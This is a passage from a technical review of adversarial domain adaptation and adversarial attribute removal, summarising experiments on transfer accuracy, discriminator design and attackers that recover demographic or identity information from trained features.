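In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied contrastive pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled images of both domains to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. After further training on source labels, such networks were competitive with strong adaptation methods, although their features differed substantially between domains. Their explanation is that the network stores class and domain separately, so a classifier that learns the class on the source can use the same directions on the target. The earlier example with one number for the label and another for the domain has the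 same structure.

### Matching at different depths

Shu and colleagues measured target accuracy and how easy it is to identify the domain as they moved the discriminator through a network. They trained DANN from MNIST to SVHN eight times, each time attaching the discriminator to a different one of the last eight layers. The layers are numbered backward from the output layer, L-0, to L-7. Everything up to the chosen layer acts as the encoder, so attaching the discriminator to a later layer makes the encoder deeper.

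After training, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the domain from that layer's output and used its loss to compute a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They do not state a unit, but their losses use natural logarithms, so the values are presumably in nats, and the maximum would be ln 2, or about 0.693.

| Discriminator at | Divergence, at least | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
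|---|---|---|---|
| L-7 | 0.644 | 99.0% | 52.5% |
| L-6 | 0.486 | 99.2% | 60.3% |
| L-5 | 0.235 | 99.3% | 57.9% |
| L-4 | 0.012 | 97.0% | 40.0% |
| L-3 | 0.036 | 94.8% | 33.8% |
| L-2 (unstable) | 0.353 | 16.4% | 10.3% |
| L-1 | 0.002 | 98.6% | 35.0% |
| L-0 (unstable) | 0.001 | 78.0% | 24.7% |

Matching at L-4 gave a target accuracy of 40.0%, although it satisfied the usual rule of thumb of low source error and a confused discriminator. The network classified 97% of source examples correctly, and the matching removed nearly all the domain information that a logistic regression could use. An unadapted network in the same paper scored 40.9% on the target, apparently with the same preprocessing, so the matching seems to have gained nothing. At L-6 the divergence was at least 70% of its maximum, and target accuracy was about 20 points higher than at L-4.

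Training was unstable at L-0 and L-2, so those rows provide little evidence about matching. At L-2, the network did not learn even the source digits.

Moving the discriminator changes the capacity of the encoder as well as the separability of the features, so the table doesn't prove that a visible domain helps. L-7, with the most visible domain, also did worse than L-5 and L-6. In Shu and colleagues' more careful reading, a deeper encoder has more freedom to match the distributions without hurting source accuracy, and some of the resulting matches put target digits in the wrong classes. The results fit their theoretical argument that matching is a weak constraint on a flexible encoder.

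Shu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with VADA, their extension of DANN that penalizes uncertain or unstable predictions. Target accuracy rose from 40.0% to 61.5% at L-4 and was between 70% and 74% at L-5 to L-7. They conclude that, with the penalties, the combination of low divergence and high source accuracy is more closely associated with good transfer. Their results support this only weakly, because among the four layers that kept source accuracy above 96%, L-4 had the lowest divergence and again the lowest target accuracy.

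### Training for too long

Zhao and colleagues tracked target accuracy while training DANN on four pairs of digit datasets drawn from MNIST, SVHN and USPS (digits from the US postal service), with every image shrunk to 16 by 16 grey pixels. In all four, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked in fewer than 10 iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The size of the decline is hard to state exactly because the results are shown as curves with straight lines fitted to them, but all four lines slope downwards.

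The paper attributes the decline, which is the kind of harm its lower bound predicts, to the different label proportions in the three datasets. Further experiments with deliberately unbalanced datasets and larger networks showed similar declines.

Ordinary overfitting to the source may also explain some of the decline in target accuracy. Ganin and colleagues had noticed the same pattern on the Office photographs, where target accuracy slipped as source accuracy kept improving. The slip became much larger when they switched off the discriminator, so they concluded that adversarial training was reducing it. Zhao and colleagues' curves cannot separate the two explanations, because they show the unadapted network as a single horizontal line instead of a curve over the same iterations.

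Whatever the cause, the peak in target accuracy is a problem in practice because finding it requires target labels. The two signals a developer can monitor, source error and discriminator error, may both look fine while target accuracy falls.

### Smaller and larger discriminators

Wulfmeier, Bewley and Posner (2017), in *Addressing Appearance Change in Outdoor Robotics with Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, tested the effect of discriminator size. The task was to recognise which of 20 places in Oxford appeared in an image from a car's camera. The source data were 9,000 labelled images from overcast days, and the target data were 9,000 unlabelled images from sunny days. They started from AlexNet, an image network already trained on ImageNet, and repeated each setting five times.

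They cut AlexNet at some layer, used the part before the cut as the encoder, and made two copies of the part after it, one as the task classifier and one as the discriminator. By default, the discriminator is therefore about as powerful as the task classifier, as the condition H_y ⊆ H_d requires. To check the theory, they removed two fully connected layers from the discriminator or added two, leaving the task classifier unchanged.

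| Cut after layer | Two layers removed | Unchanged | Two layers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.8% | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| 4 | 74.5% | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| 5 | 79.0% | 81.1% | 80.4% |

Shrinking the discriminator lowered target accuracy at every cut, and by 7.6 points at the best one. Deepening the discriminator lowered accuracy slightly at two cuts and raised it slightly at the third. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the deeper discriminator overfits to differences between the two training sets, but the evidence that it hurt accuracy is weak. At the best cut the drop was 1.5 points, and individual runs varied by about 2. The unchanged design with a cut after layer 3 scored 76.3% in this comparison and 78.9% in another in the same paper.

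In this experiment, a discriminator weaker than the task classifier reduced accuracy, and a stronger one brought no gain, roughly as expected from transfer theory.

Initialization, early training and the choice of adversarial loss mattered as much. Accuracy was 82.0% when the network started from AlexNet's pretrained weights and had a period of ordinary training before the adversary started. It was 72.0% without the period of ordinary training and 52.7% without the pretrained weights. Gradient reversal reached 76.3% at its best weight, 10⁻⁷, and became unstable above about 10⁻². The encoder loss with flipped labels, which Wulfmeier and colleagues call a confusion loss, reached 82.0%.

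The unadapted network scored 68.0% on sunny images and one trained on labelled sunny images scored 88.0%, so the best adapted version closed about 70% of the gap. Adaptation from day to night worked much less well. The unadapted network scored 26.8%, the adapted one 30.2%, and one trained with target labels 90.4%. The gain of 3.4 points was smaller than the variation between runs. Images of the same roads in sun and cloud differ in little but the light, while most of what a camera records by day is missing from a picture taken at night.

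The method was also applied to marking which parts of an image a car could drive on, adapting between images from midday and early evening. It raised mean average precision from 75.1% to 85.3%, compared with 93.9% when training used target labels.

### Stronger baselines

The gains of 2016 depended partly on how weak the unadapted networks were. In 2018, Shu and colleagues built their own version of DANN with a different network and applied *instance normalization* to the images. This rescales each colour channel of each image to the same mean and spread, which removes overall differences in brightness and contrast before training starts. The table compares their target accuracies with the earlier ones.

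| Source and target | Source only, 2016 | DANN, 2016 | Source only, 2018 | DANN, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 59.9% | 94.6% |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 86.2% | 97.5% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 90.1% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 82.4% | 68.3% |
| MNIST to SVHN | about 25% | no gain | 40.9% | 60.6% |

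DANN now clearly succeeded on MNIST to SVHN, where it had originally failed. On SVHN to MNIST, one of its original successes, the unadapted network now scored 82.4% and DANN lowered that by 14 points. Adaptation that leaves a network worse than it was is usually called *negative transfer*.

The way researchers choose settings also affects the comparison. For their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues used a fixed schedule for λ and no target labels. Shu and colleagues chose their loss weights using 1,000 labelled target images, which a developer would not have in the situation the method is meant for. On three of their eight tasks, they set the weight of the domain loss to zero, so their final method used no discriminator on those tasks. One of the three was adapting from STL-10 to CIFAR-10, two collections of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The unadapted network scored 62.6%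 there and DANN 62.7%, while the penalties on uncertain and unstable predictions alone gave 71.4%.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, a test bed in which a network trains on several labelled domains and is then tested on one it has never seen. When every method was tuned equally, ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as the specialised algorithms, including DANN. They argued that a proposed method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. DomainBed is a harder test than DANN was designed for, because it provides no target data during training.

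*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added unlabelled examples to eight datasets from WILDS, a collection of shifts that occur in practice, such as those between tissue slides from different hospitals or wildlife photographs from different camera traps. The paper compared domain-invariant training with other ways of using unlabelled data and found only limited success for any of them.

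### Large pretrained models

Most current systems start from a large model pretrained on a great deal of unlabelled data, and it is not obvious that an adversary improves its features. In their speech experiments, Kaloga and Kodrasi froze HuBERT, a large model pretrained on speech recordings, and trained a small network on its output to recognise the speaker's emotion. The score is the share of examples of each emotion that the network recognises, averaged over the emotions. The table shows how much each method changed this score on the target, in percentage points, compared with no adaptation.

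| Kind of shift | DANN | CDAN | No separate discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between English datasets (6 pairs) | −0.1 | +2.1 | +7.3 |
| Between languages (12 pairs) | −8.2 | −0.2 | +5.0 |
| Added background noise (7 datasets) | −1.2 | +2.0 | +4.0 |

Between languages, DANN improved on the unadapted network in only two of the twelve pairs. The worst loss was 25.6 points, from French to German. There was plenty of room for improvement, since an unadapted classifier trained on the French recordings with HuBERT features got 72.0% on French and 51.3% on German.

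DANN did well on a different speech task, diagnosing Parkinson's disease from recordings of people with and without it. The shift was again added noise. DANN raised diagnostic accuracy by 10.2 points, CDAN by 10.7 and the method without a discriminator by 14.6.

Two features of the design limit what the results show about large models in general. First, adaptation could change only the small network of two to four hidden layers on top of HuBERT, not HuBERT itself. Second, Kaloga and Kodrasi chose all settings, including DANN's λ schedule, by accuracy on held-out *source* data. This properly avoids using target labels, but source accuracy doesn't directly show which schedule transfers best. DANN might have lost less accuracy with better settings, but a developer would face the same difficulty in choosing them, so the losses fairly represent the risk.

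Pretraining can also matter more than the adversary. In the Oxford experiment, the pretrained AlexNet without adaptation scored 68.0%, while the adapted network without pretrained weights scored 52.7%.

### Simulated and measured radiation

Adversarial adaptation still does well in some fields, and is often used to adapt models trained on simulated data to real data. Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, trained networks to identify radioactive isotopes from the energies of the gamma rays they emit. Measuring and labelling real sources is slow and expensive, so they generated 1.4 million labelled spectra with a simulator and adapted the networks to real measurements from two types of handheld detector, about 15,000 from one and 10,000 from the other. They compared seven adaptation methods on five network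 designs and trained each combination ten times.

DANN improved accuracy on the real spectra for every design and both detectors. On the first detector, the unadapted networks scored between 74% and 80%, and DANN scored between 88% and 93%. Maximum mean discrepancy, which uses no adversary, did about as well on most designs. For the convolutional network, an even simpler method that matches only the covariances of the features did best. Each spectrum contained one isotope and had a strong signal, and networks trained on labelled real spectra made no errors, so this was an easy task with a large gap between simulation and measurement.

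Lalor and colleagues ran a third comparison between two different simulators, with mixtures of up to 14 isotopes. They scored how closely the predicted mixture matched the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. DANN raised the score by 0.03 to 0.06 on four designs and lowered it slightly on the convolutional network. Training on target labels gave about 0.89.

They then drew two-dimensional maps of the features for one of their designs. Between the two simulators, adaptation visibly brought the domains together, but the score rose only from 0.653 to 0.691. Between simulation and measurement, the map looked much the same before and after adaptation, but accuracy rose from 75.4% to 89.8%. Such maps can distort distances, so they are weak evidence. Still, as in the layer experiment, the amount of visible mixing was a poor guide to the gain in accuracy.

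### Adult and newborn brains

*Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (Moore, Leijser and colleagues, 2026) uses a discriminator without any data from the target domain. Magnetic resonance scans are slow, and newborns do not lie still. A scanner can save time by recording only a quarter or an eighth of the usual measurements, if a network can reconstruct the image from them. Public training data come mostly from adults, whose brains look different. For example, the contrast between white and grey matter is inverted in newborns.

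Moore and colleagues trained on 50 adult scans and on copies in which they swapped the brightness of white and grey matter and softened the edges. They trained the discriminator to tell the original slices from the altered ones. They tested on 30 newborn scans. The table shows structural similarity, which measures agreement with the full scan and equals 1 for a perfect match.

| Training | Newborns, a quarter of the data | Newborns, an eighth of the data |
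|---|---|---|
| Adult scans only | 0.866 | 0.766 |
| With altered copies | 0.895 | 0.814 |
| With altered copies and a discriminator | 0.924 | 0.848 |

The discriminator helped about as much as the altered copies had. However, with an eighth of the data, the peak signal-to-noise ratio was slightly lower with the discriminator than without it (29.4 against 29.6 decibels). On adult scans with a quarter of the data, it fell from 38.4 to 35.3 decibels, or roughly twice the squared error. The statistical tests compare scans, not repeated training runs, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained.

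It is not obvious why this should work, because the Ben-David bound contains the divergence between source and target, and the discriminator here compared two sources. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, examine this mismatch. They extend an earlier result to obtain a bound for a network that trains on several sources and never sees the target. Apart from the source errors and the joint errors, it has two terms:

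- half the largest divergence between any two sources
- half the divergence between the target and the nearest member of a reference set, for example the set of all mixtures of the sources

Aligning the sources reduces the first of these terms but not necessarily the second. It also changes the reference set. If all sources have the same feature distribution, every mixture of them is that distribution, so the target can only be compared with that one. For the scans, the bound suggests that hiding the difference between original and altered adult slices helps on newborn slices only if they also end up near the adult ones, which depends on how well the alteration imitates a newborn brain. Moore and colleagues' two-dimensional feature maps showed more overlap among the three groups, though they treat the maps as suggestive and not as evidence of a mechanism.

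### Robots that stop relying on the camera angle

In robotics, adversarial training has been useful even when nobody expects the features to become indistinguishable. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. If the camera in the training data is always on the left when the task is to pick up one bowl and always on the right when it is to pick up another, a model can learn to choose the bowl by the camera angle and ignore the instruction. It would then pick the wrong bowl when given the first instruction with the camera on the right.

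Models trained on the same demonstrations differed in how often they took the shortcut. The small model SmolVLA did not take it at any of three camera-angle differences, while larger models did. To discourage the shortcut, Gerigk and colleagues added a small classifier that predicts the task from the visual features alone, with a gradient reversal layer in front of it. Each task is treated as a domain. They report that, in simulation and on real robots, this made models more reliable on new combinations of instruction and camera angle and often eliminated the shortcut.

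They do not try to remove every trace of the task from the visual features, which they consider infeasible when the camera angles differ strongly. They explain that the visual features keep changing during training as the encoder works against the classifier. The part of the model that chooses the movements therefore cannot rely on these features to identify the task, so it learns to use the instruction, which stays the same. On this account, the method works because of the same constant shifting that makes adversarial training hard to control, and the domain can still be readable from the features at the end.

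### What target accuracy cannot measure

In each of these experiments, researchers train one network, run its task classifier on labelled examples from one target domain, and count the errors. The result is direct evidence that the adapted network is useful on that target, but weaker evidence about other targets, as the Oxford car experiment showed at night.

The same design cannot establish what an attacker could recover. In the layer experiment, DANN reached its highest target accuracy with the discriminator at L-6. The features of that network carried at least 0.486 nats of information about the domain, or 0.70 of the one bit needed to identify it. The best possible attacker could therefore name the domain correctly at least 85% of the time. This leak does no harm when the task is reading house numbers, but one of the same size would matter if the features were meant to hide gender.

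A logistic regression gives a lower bound of 0.012 on the divergence for the network at L-4, which makes that network look much safer. However, the regression would miss the domain if the encoder had stored it as the product of two signs. Target accuracy cannot show whether that happened, because the task classifier can give the same predictions either way.

The other measurements of separability in these studies have the same limit. Ganin and colleagues used a linear classifier on the review features, and Moore and colleagues used two-dimensional maps. These methods can help explain why a network transfers, but they don't replace an attacker trained on the frozen features as a test for leakage.

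## Experiments that attack the finished features

To attack finished features, researchers freeze the trained encoder, train a new attacker to predict the attribute from the encoder's features, and compare the attacker's score with the discriminator's final score. The gap shows how far developers could trust the discriminator's failure as a sign that the attribute was gone. Researchers also need the attacker's score on features from a network trained without an adversary. If the attacker does worse on the adversarially trained features, adversarial training has removed some of the information the attacker could use.

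### An attacker with the discriminator's own design

Elazar and Goldberg ran this test on tweets. Their encoder is a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word and outputs its final state as the feature vector. The discriminator and the attacker each have one hidden layer of 300 units. For race, they took 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets from a much larger corpus. A statistical model assigned the corpus's race labels using the author's location and the words of the tweets, and they kept only tweets labeled with more than 80% confidence. Race is therefore easier to predict from these tweets than from most writing.

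An attacker recovered race with 64.5% accuracy from the features of an encoder trained only to predict a tweet's mood. Elazar and Goldberg then added a discriminator with gradient reversal. The discriminator's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there, and was 49.0% after 50 epochs, or passes through the training tweets. A fresh attacker with the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets as the discriminator, reached 56.0%.

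They repeated the test with another task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, and with gender and age, using tweets by 436 people.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
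| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training reduced the leak in every row. For mood and race, the attacker's margin over chance fell from 14.5 points to 6.0, a drop of nearly three fifths. For gender, the margin fell by only about a sixth. The discriminator finished within about four points of chance in all four cases, so its score did not show how much of the leak remained. An attacker no deeper than the discriminator could still find the remaining leak when it was trained after the features had stopped changing.

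The 56.0% may also be a low estimate. Elazar and Goldberg note that the attacker trained on the same tweets whose features the encoder had learned to clean, which is the hardest case for an attacker. When they used 166,000 tweets that had played no part in adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%. The 64.5% comes from the development tweets, so it is not directly comparable with the 59.7%.

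An encoder trained to predict mood did not fully remove information about race, even from its own training tweets. An attacker trained on the encoder's features for 90% of those tweets predicted race in the remaining 10% with 62.2% accuracy. The leak therefore can't be explained solely by the encoder failing on new tweets.

They also tried to locate the leak within the encoder by swapping parts between two networks, one leaky and one trained against five discriminators. An attacker reached 67.8% accuracy when the leaky recurrent part was combined with the cleaner word vectors, and 59.3% when the cleaner recurrent part was combined with the leaky word vectors. Most of the leak therefore came from the recurrent part. The word vectors contributed too, perhaps because rare words get few updates during training. Consistent with this, tweets that at least nine of ten attackers classified correctly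 contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers were split.

### Wider discriminators, larger weights and ensembles

To strengthen the discriminator, Elazar and Goldberg widened its hidden layer to as many as 8,000 units, raised λ, and trained several discriminators at once from different random starting weights. The attacker kept its 300 units throughout. The table gives the attacker's accuracy for some of these settings.

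| Discriminator | Race (mood task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| 500 units | 56.7% | 58.1% | 54.3% |
| 8,000 units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| λ = 2 | 57.3% | 42.8% | 58.5% |
| λ = 3 | 60.2% | 56.4% | 43.7% |
| Two discriminators | 57.4% | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| Five discriminators | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

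No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the leak. A discriminator with 8,000 units helped with gender, but the attacker did slightly better on age than with no discriminator. Five discriminators did well on all three attributes but made training harder. The mood classifier stayed at chance for five epochs before it began to learn, and with ten discriminators it never learned. It also stayed at 50% with λ = 5. Deeper discriminators, dropout, resetting weights to random values every few epochs, and starting the discriminator's training early did not improve the results.

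The scores don't fall steadily as the discriminator gets wider or λ gets larger. With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error of one accuracy is about half a point, so the size of the test set cannot explain swings of three or four points. Much of the variation probably comes from random differences between training runs. If so, a developer who tries several settings once each and keeps the best may have kept a lucky run.

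Scores below 50% also count as leaks. An attacker that gets gender right 42.8% of the time would be right 57.2% of the time if you reversed its answers, so Elazar and Goldberg measure the distance from 50% in either direction.

Strengthening the discriminator did more harm when the attribute was related to the task. In the training set, one racial group wrote most of the positive tweets and the other wrote most of the negative ones. On balanced test data, the attacker recovered race with 73.5% accuracy when the features were trained without a discriminator and 60.6% with the standard one. Every wider discriminator left the attacker more accurate than the standard one did, at between 63.8% and 69.4%. Using five discriminators lowered the attacker's accuracy to 58.6%.

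### Leaks that do not carry over to new samples

A successful attacker may have learned something peculiar to one dataset. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, raised this objection to the gender and age results in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They retrained the networks, set aside 10,000 tweets by people who did not appear in the training data, and then applied the same attackers to text from other sources.

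| Test text | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| New tweets by 100 authors | | | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Other tweets with gender labels | | | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

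Most scores are close to chance outside the original collection, even without adversarial training. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied on correlations specific to the sample, which would not bias a model's decisions on new data.

A few scores stay above chance but are hard to interpret. If the 49,600 tweets by 100 authors were independent, a score of 52.6% would be more than 11 standard errors above chance. But one person's tweets resemble one another, so the sample may carry little more information than 100 independent observations. The standard error would then be about 5 points.

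The objection does not explain the race result. Barrett and colleagues tested only gender and age, whose labels come from 436 people with up to 1,000 tweets each, so an attacker could have learned the habits of individual authors and remembered their gender. The race corpus has 2.8 million users, and there the attacker did better on unseen tweets than on the original ones. But those tweets came from the same corpus, and their race labels were derived partly from word choice. The result shows that the leak extends to new tweets of the same kind, but not that the attacker would work on hotel reviews.

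An attacker trained on tweets may fail on hotel reviews because of the domain shift, so its failure doesn't prove that the features hide the attribute. Someone with a few thousand labelled reviews could train a new attacker on them, but Barrett and colleagues did not try this.

Whether a sample-specific leak matters depends on the goal. A hiring system that scores new applicants gains nothing from a correlation that exists only in old data. But a hospital searching a shared collection of X-ray features for patients with chest tubes can use any correlation in that collection, even an accidental one. Barrett and colleagues describe their results as "orthogonal" to the main 2018 finding that adversarial training does not always remove the attribute.

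### Photographs, health records and reviews

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, extended the attack beyond tweets. They call it overlearning when a network trained for a simple task also learns to recognise attributes that the task doesn't need. They trained networks on seven datasets, with and without hiding an attribute. The attacker again had the same design as the discriminator, here with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. The attacker's training set was half the size of the network's.

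| Data and task | Hidden attribute | Most common answer | No hiding | Adversarial training | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, mortality index | Age group | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% |
| UTKFace photographs, gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Places365 photographs, indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| Tweets, author's age | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | |
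| Yelp reviews, score | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | |
| PIPA photographs, person shown | Whether two heads are from one photograph | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 82.0% |

The last column shows results from training without a discriminator. The encoder adds noise to the features, and the loss penalises estimates of how much the features reveal about the input and the attribute. This hid the scene type far better than adversarial training did, but it was no better on faces and worse on the PIPA photographs, where it also cut task accuracy from 77.3% to 29.6%.

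Adversarial training had almost no effect on the health records. On PIPA it removed nearly all of the attacker's advantage, but task accuracy fell by 25 points. On the tweets, task accuracy fell by 18 points and the attacker's accuracy by only 4. Raising the adversarial weight did not reliably help, and on UTKFace and Yelp the attacker became more accurate.

Earlier reports of success depended partly on a weak attacker. Song and Shmatikov point out that Qizhe Xie and colleagues tested their features in 2017 with logistic regression, although the discriminator used to train the encoder was a stronger network. An encoder that has learned to defeat a multi-layer network will often defeat a linear classifier too, so the test was almost certain to suggest that the features hid the attribute. Attackers as strong as the discriminator predicted the attribute much more accurately.

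### Mapping the features back

Song and Shmatikov then gave the attacker an extra step, which requires running its own photographs through the defended encoder.

1. The attacker trains a separate network to predict race directly from its own labelled photographs. Nobody has tried to hide race from this network's features.
2. It runs each photograph through both networks, which gives a pair of vectors, one with race hidden and one without.
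3. It trains a small network to turn the first vector into the second, by minimising the squared distance between them. At the same time, it trains a classifier to predict race from the result.
4. It applies the small network and the classifier to the features it wants to attack.

On UTKFace, the extra step raised the attacker's accuracy on race from 53.28% to 59.38%. Accuracy without any hiding was 62.18%, so the step recovered about two thirds of what the plain attacker had lost to adversarial training. Accuracy rose from 12.6% to 19.7% on Places365 and from 27.3% to 31.4% on Yelp. On the health records, where there was almost nothing to recover, the gain was half a point. For features trained with the information penalty, the gain on UTKFace was only 1 point.

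The small network adds no information about race, but it makes the attacker more powerful. The attacker gains an extra layer, and each photograph now gives it a whole target vector, which is a richer training signal than a single label. The 53.28% result therefore depended on the original attacker's abilities as well as on the features.

### Attributes that the discriminator never saw

A discriminator can only learn an attribute that varies in its training data. Song and Shmatikov trained UTKFace gender classifiers on faces of a single race, once for each of four groups, and then attacked their features using photographs of all four. The attacker identified race with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost the same as the 62.2% for a network trained on every group. Developers who wanted such a network to hide race would have had no faces of other races with which to train a discriminator, and could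 have tested for the leak only by collecting them.

The next experiment assumed an attacker who has the encoder and can read its earlier layers. The encoder was trained to predict gender from photographs of 500 people while hiding their identity. Attaching a discriminator to the last layer left task accuracy unchanged, but a network built on the third layer and trained further on a small set of labelled photographs identified people 7.4 points more accurately than one trained from scratch. Attaching the discriminator to the first layer prevented an attacker from reusing that layer. Task accuracy then fell by 1.7 points at a moderate discriminator weight and by 45 points at twice that weight. A developer who ships the encoder to phones therefore needs to test more layers than one who publishes only the final features.

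### Known and unknown voices

Changing which people are in the test can reverse its result. In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) studied speech recognition in which a phone runs the encoder and sends features to a server, which turns them into text. To hide who was speaking, they trained a discriminator to tell 251 speakers apart and reversed its gradient.

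They attacked the features in two ways. In *identification*, a classifier picks which of the 251 known speakers is talking, and random guessing is right 0.4% of the time. In *verification*, a system decides whether a new recording comes from the same person as an earlier one, and none of the test speakers were used in training. Its score is the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the right speaker. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%, and a lower rate means that speakers are easier to recognise.

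| Features | Identification accuracy, 251 known speakers | Equal error rate, 29 new speakers | Word errors in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound features before the encoder | 93.1% | 5.7% | |
| Encoder, no adversary | 46.3% | 23.1% | 10.9% |
| Encoder, adversarial weight 0.5 | 6.4% | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| Encoder, adversarial weight 2 | 2.5% | 19.6% | 12.5% |

Adversarial training succeeded almost completely when judged by speaker identification. But it made new speakers no harder to verify, and the equal error rate fell by 3.5 points. The test had only 29 speakers, so this is weak evidence that adversarial training made speakers easier to verify, although the error rate fell for both men and women. Training for speech recognition alone had given far more protection, raising the equal error rate from 5.7% to 23.1%.

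Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the discriminator was never trained to verify speakers, that it or the set of 251 speakers may have been too small, or that they may not have tried the right weights. The encoder only had to confuse a classifier trained on those 251 voices, and it could do that without removing the qualities that make any voice recognisable. The identification test reused the original discriminator, trained for five more epochs on the frozen features, so a new attacker trained from scratch might have done better than 2.5%.

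### Audits since 2024

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, replaced the hand-picked attacker with an automated search over classifiers, settings and ways of preparing the data. They ran about 110,000 searches on six datasets, testing eight methods that included an adversarial one and Deep Domain Confusion. They conclude that methods whose encoders use no randomness and do not round their features have "serious issues in removing sensitive information", even when the features look fair at first.

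They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. If every layer turns different inputs into different outputs, the final features determine the input, so they keep all its information about the attribute. Their theorem assumes unlimited precision and activation functions, such as the sigmoid, that never give two inputs the same output. It also assumes that the weights keep different inputs apart, as almost any weights do on a finite dataset. The theorem does not cover encoders that add noise, round their features or use the common ReLU activation, which turns every negative number into zero, and it does not show that an attacker can find the information in practice.

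Paul and colleagues found a leak with a much simpler attacker. Their network predicts the age of mice from gene activity while hiding sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset. They trained it against a strong discriminator, which had several layers and took five steps for every two that the encoder took against it. The discriminator's loss rose and settled, which normally suggests that hiding has worked. But a logistic regression trained on the frozen features still recovered all four attributes better than a baseline trained on shuffled labels. Its accuracy mostly fell as the adversarial weight rose, though not steadily.

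A linear classifier is less powerful than this discriminator, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the leak. The discriminator may have lagged behind the encoder despite its extra steps, or overfitted to its training samples. The choice of network may also have contributed, because Paul and colleagues kept the version with the lowest age error on validation data, not the one that hid the attributes best. They attribute the leak partly to the joint error in the Ben-David bound, which does not limit what an attacker can recover. Some of the signal may have come through age itself, if the datasets covered mice of different ages.

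The same network did better at transfer. Its average error in predicting age varied less between the held-out datasets with adversarial training than without it, although sex and tissue could still be predicted from its features. Paul and colleagues note that the improvement did not grow steadily with the adversarial weight.

In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used separate discriminators with gradient reversal to hide gender, age and accent in features meant for recognising speakers. They attacked the features with a linear classifier and a small neural network. Without adversarial training, the linear classifier identified gender with 89.7% accuracy and the network with 91.0%. At the largest adversarial weight, λ = 5, these accuracies fell to 67.5% and 70.0%.

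Stronger adversarial training made speaker verification much worse, with the AUC falling from 0.830 at λ = 0.2 to 0.621 at λ = 5 (chance is 0.5). The neural network attacker could still predict age and accent at least as well as before. Its accuracy on accent rose from 30.3% without adversarial training to 41.1% at λ = 5, while the linear attacker's fell from 26.3% to 15.9%. Testing with only the linear attacker would have led to the conclusion that the accent information was nearly gone.

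It is hard to tell from these accuracies how much the features leak. Men made up 80% of the speakers, so an attacker that always answered "male" would beat both attacks on gender at λ = 5. Olijslager and colleagues trained with losses adjusted for the imbalance, which can lower plain accuracy even when the attacker has learned something. Accuracy averaged over the classes would have been easier to interpret.

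### When the attribute is related to the task

Balancing the attribute over the whole test set is not enough if it is linked to the task label. Suppose half the patients in a set of chest X-rays have a chest tube. A collapsed lung is present in 80% of the patients with a tube and in 20% of the others. The features consist of one number:

| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0 | 3 |
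| Collapsed lung | −5 | −2 |

The average for patients with a tube is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1. For the others it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. Because the averages are equal, a logistic regression trained on all the patients gives everyone a probability of one half of having a tube, and the attack seems to have failed. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the number is always 3 higher for those with a tube. An attacker who knows the diagnosis can identify every patient with a tube by using one threshold for each diagnosis.

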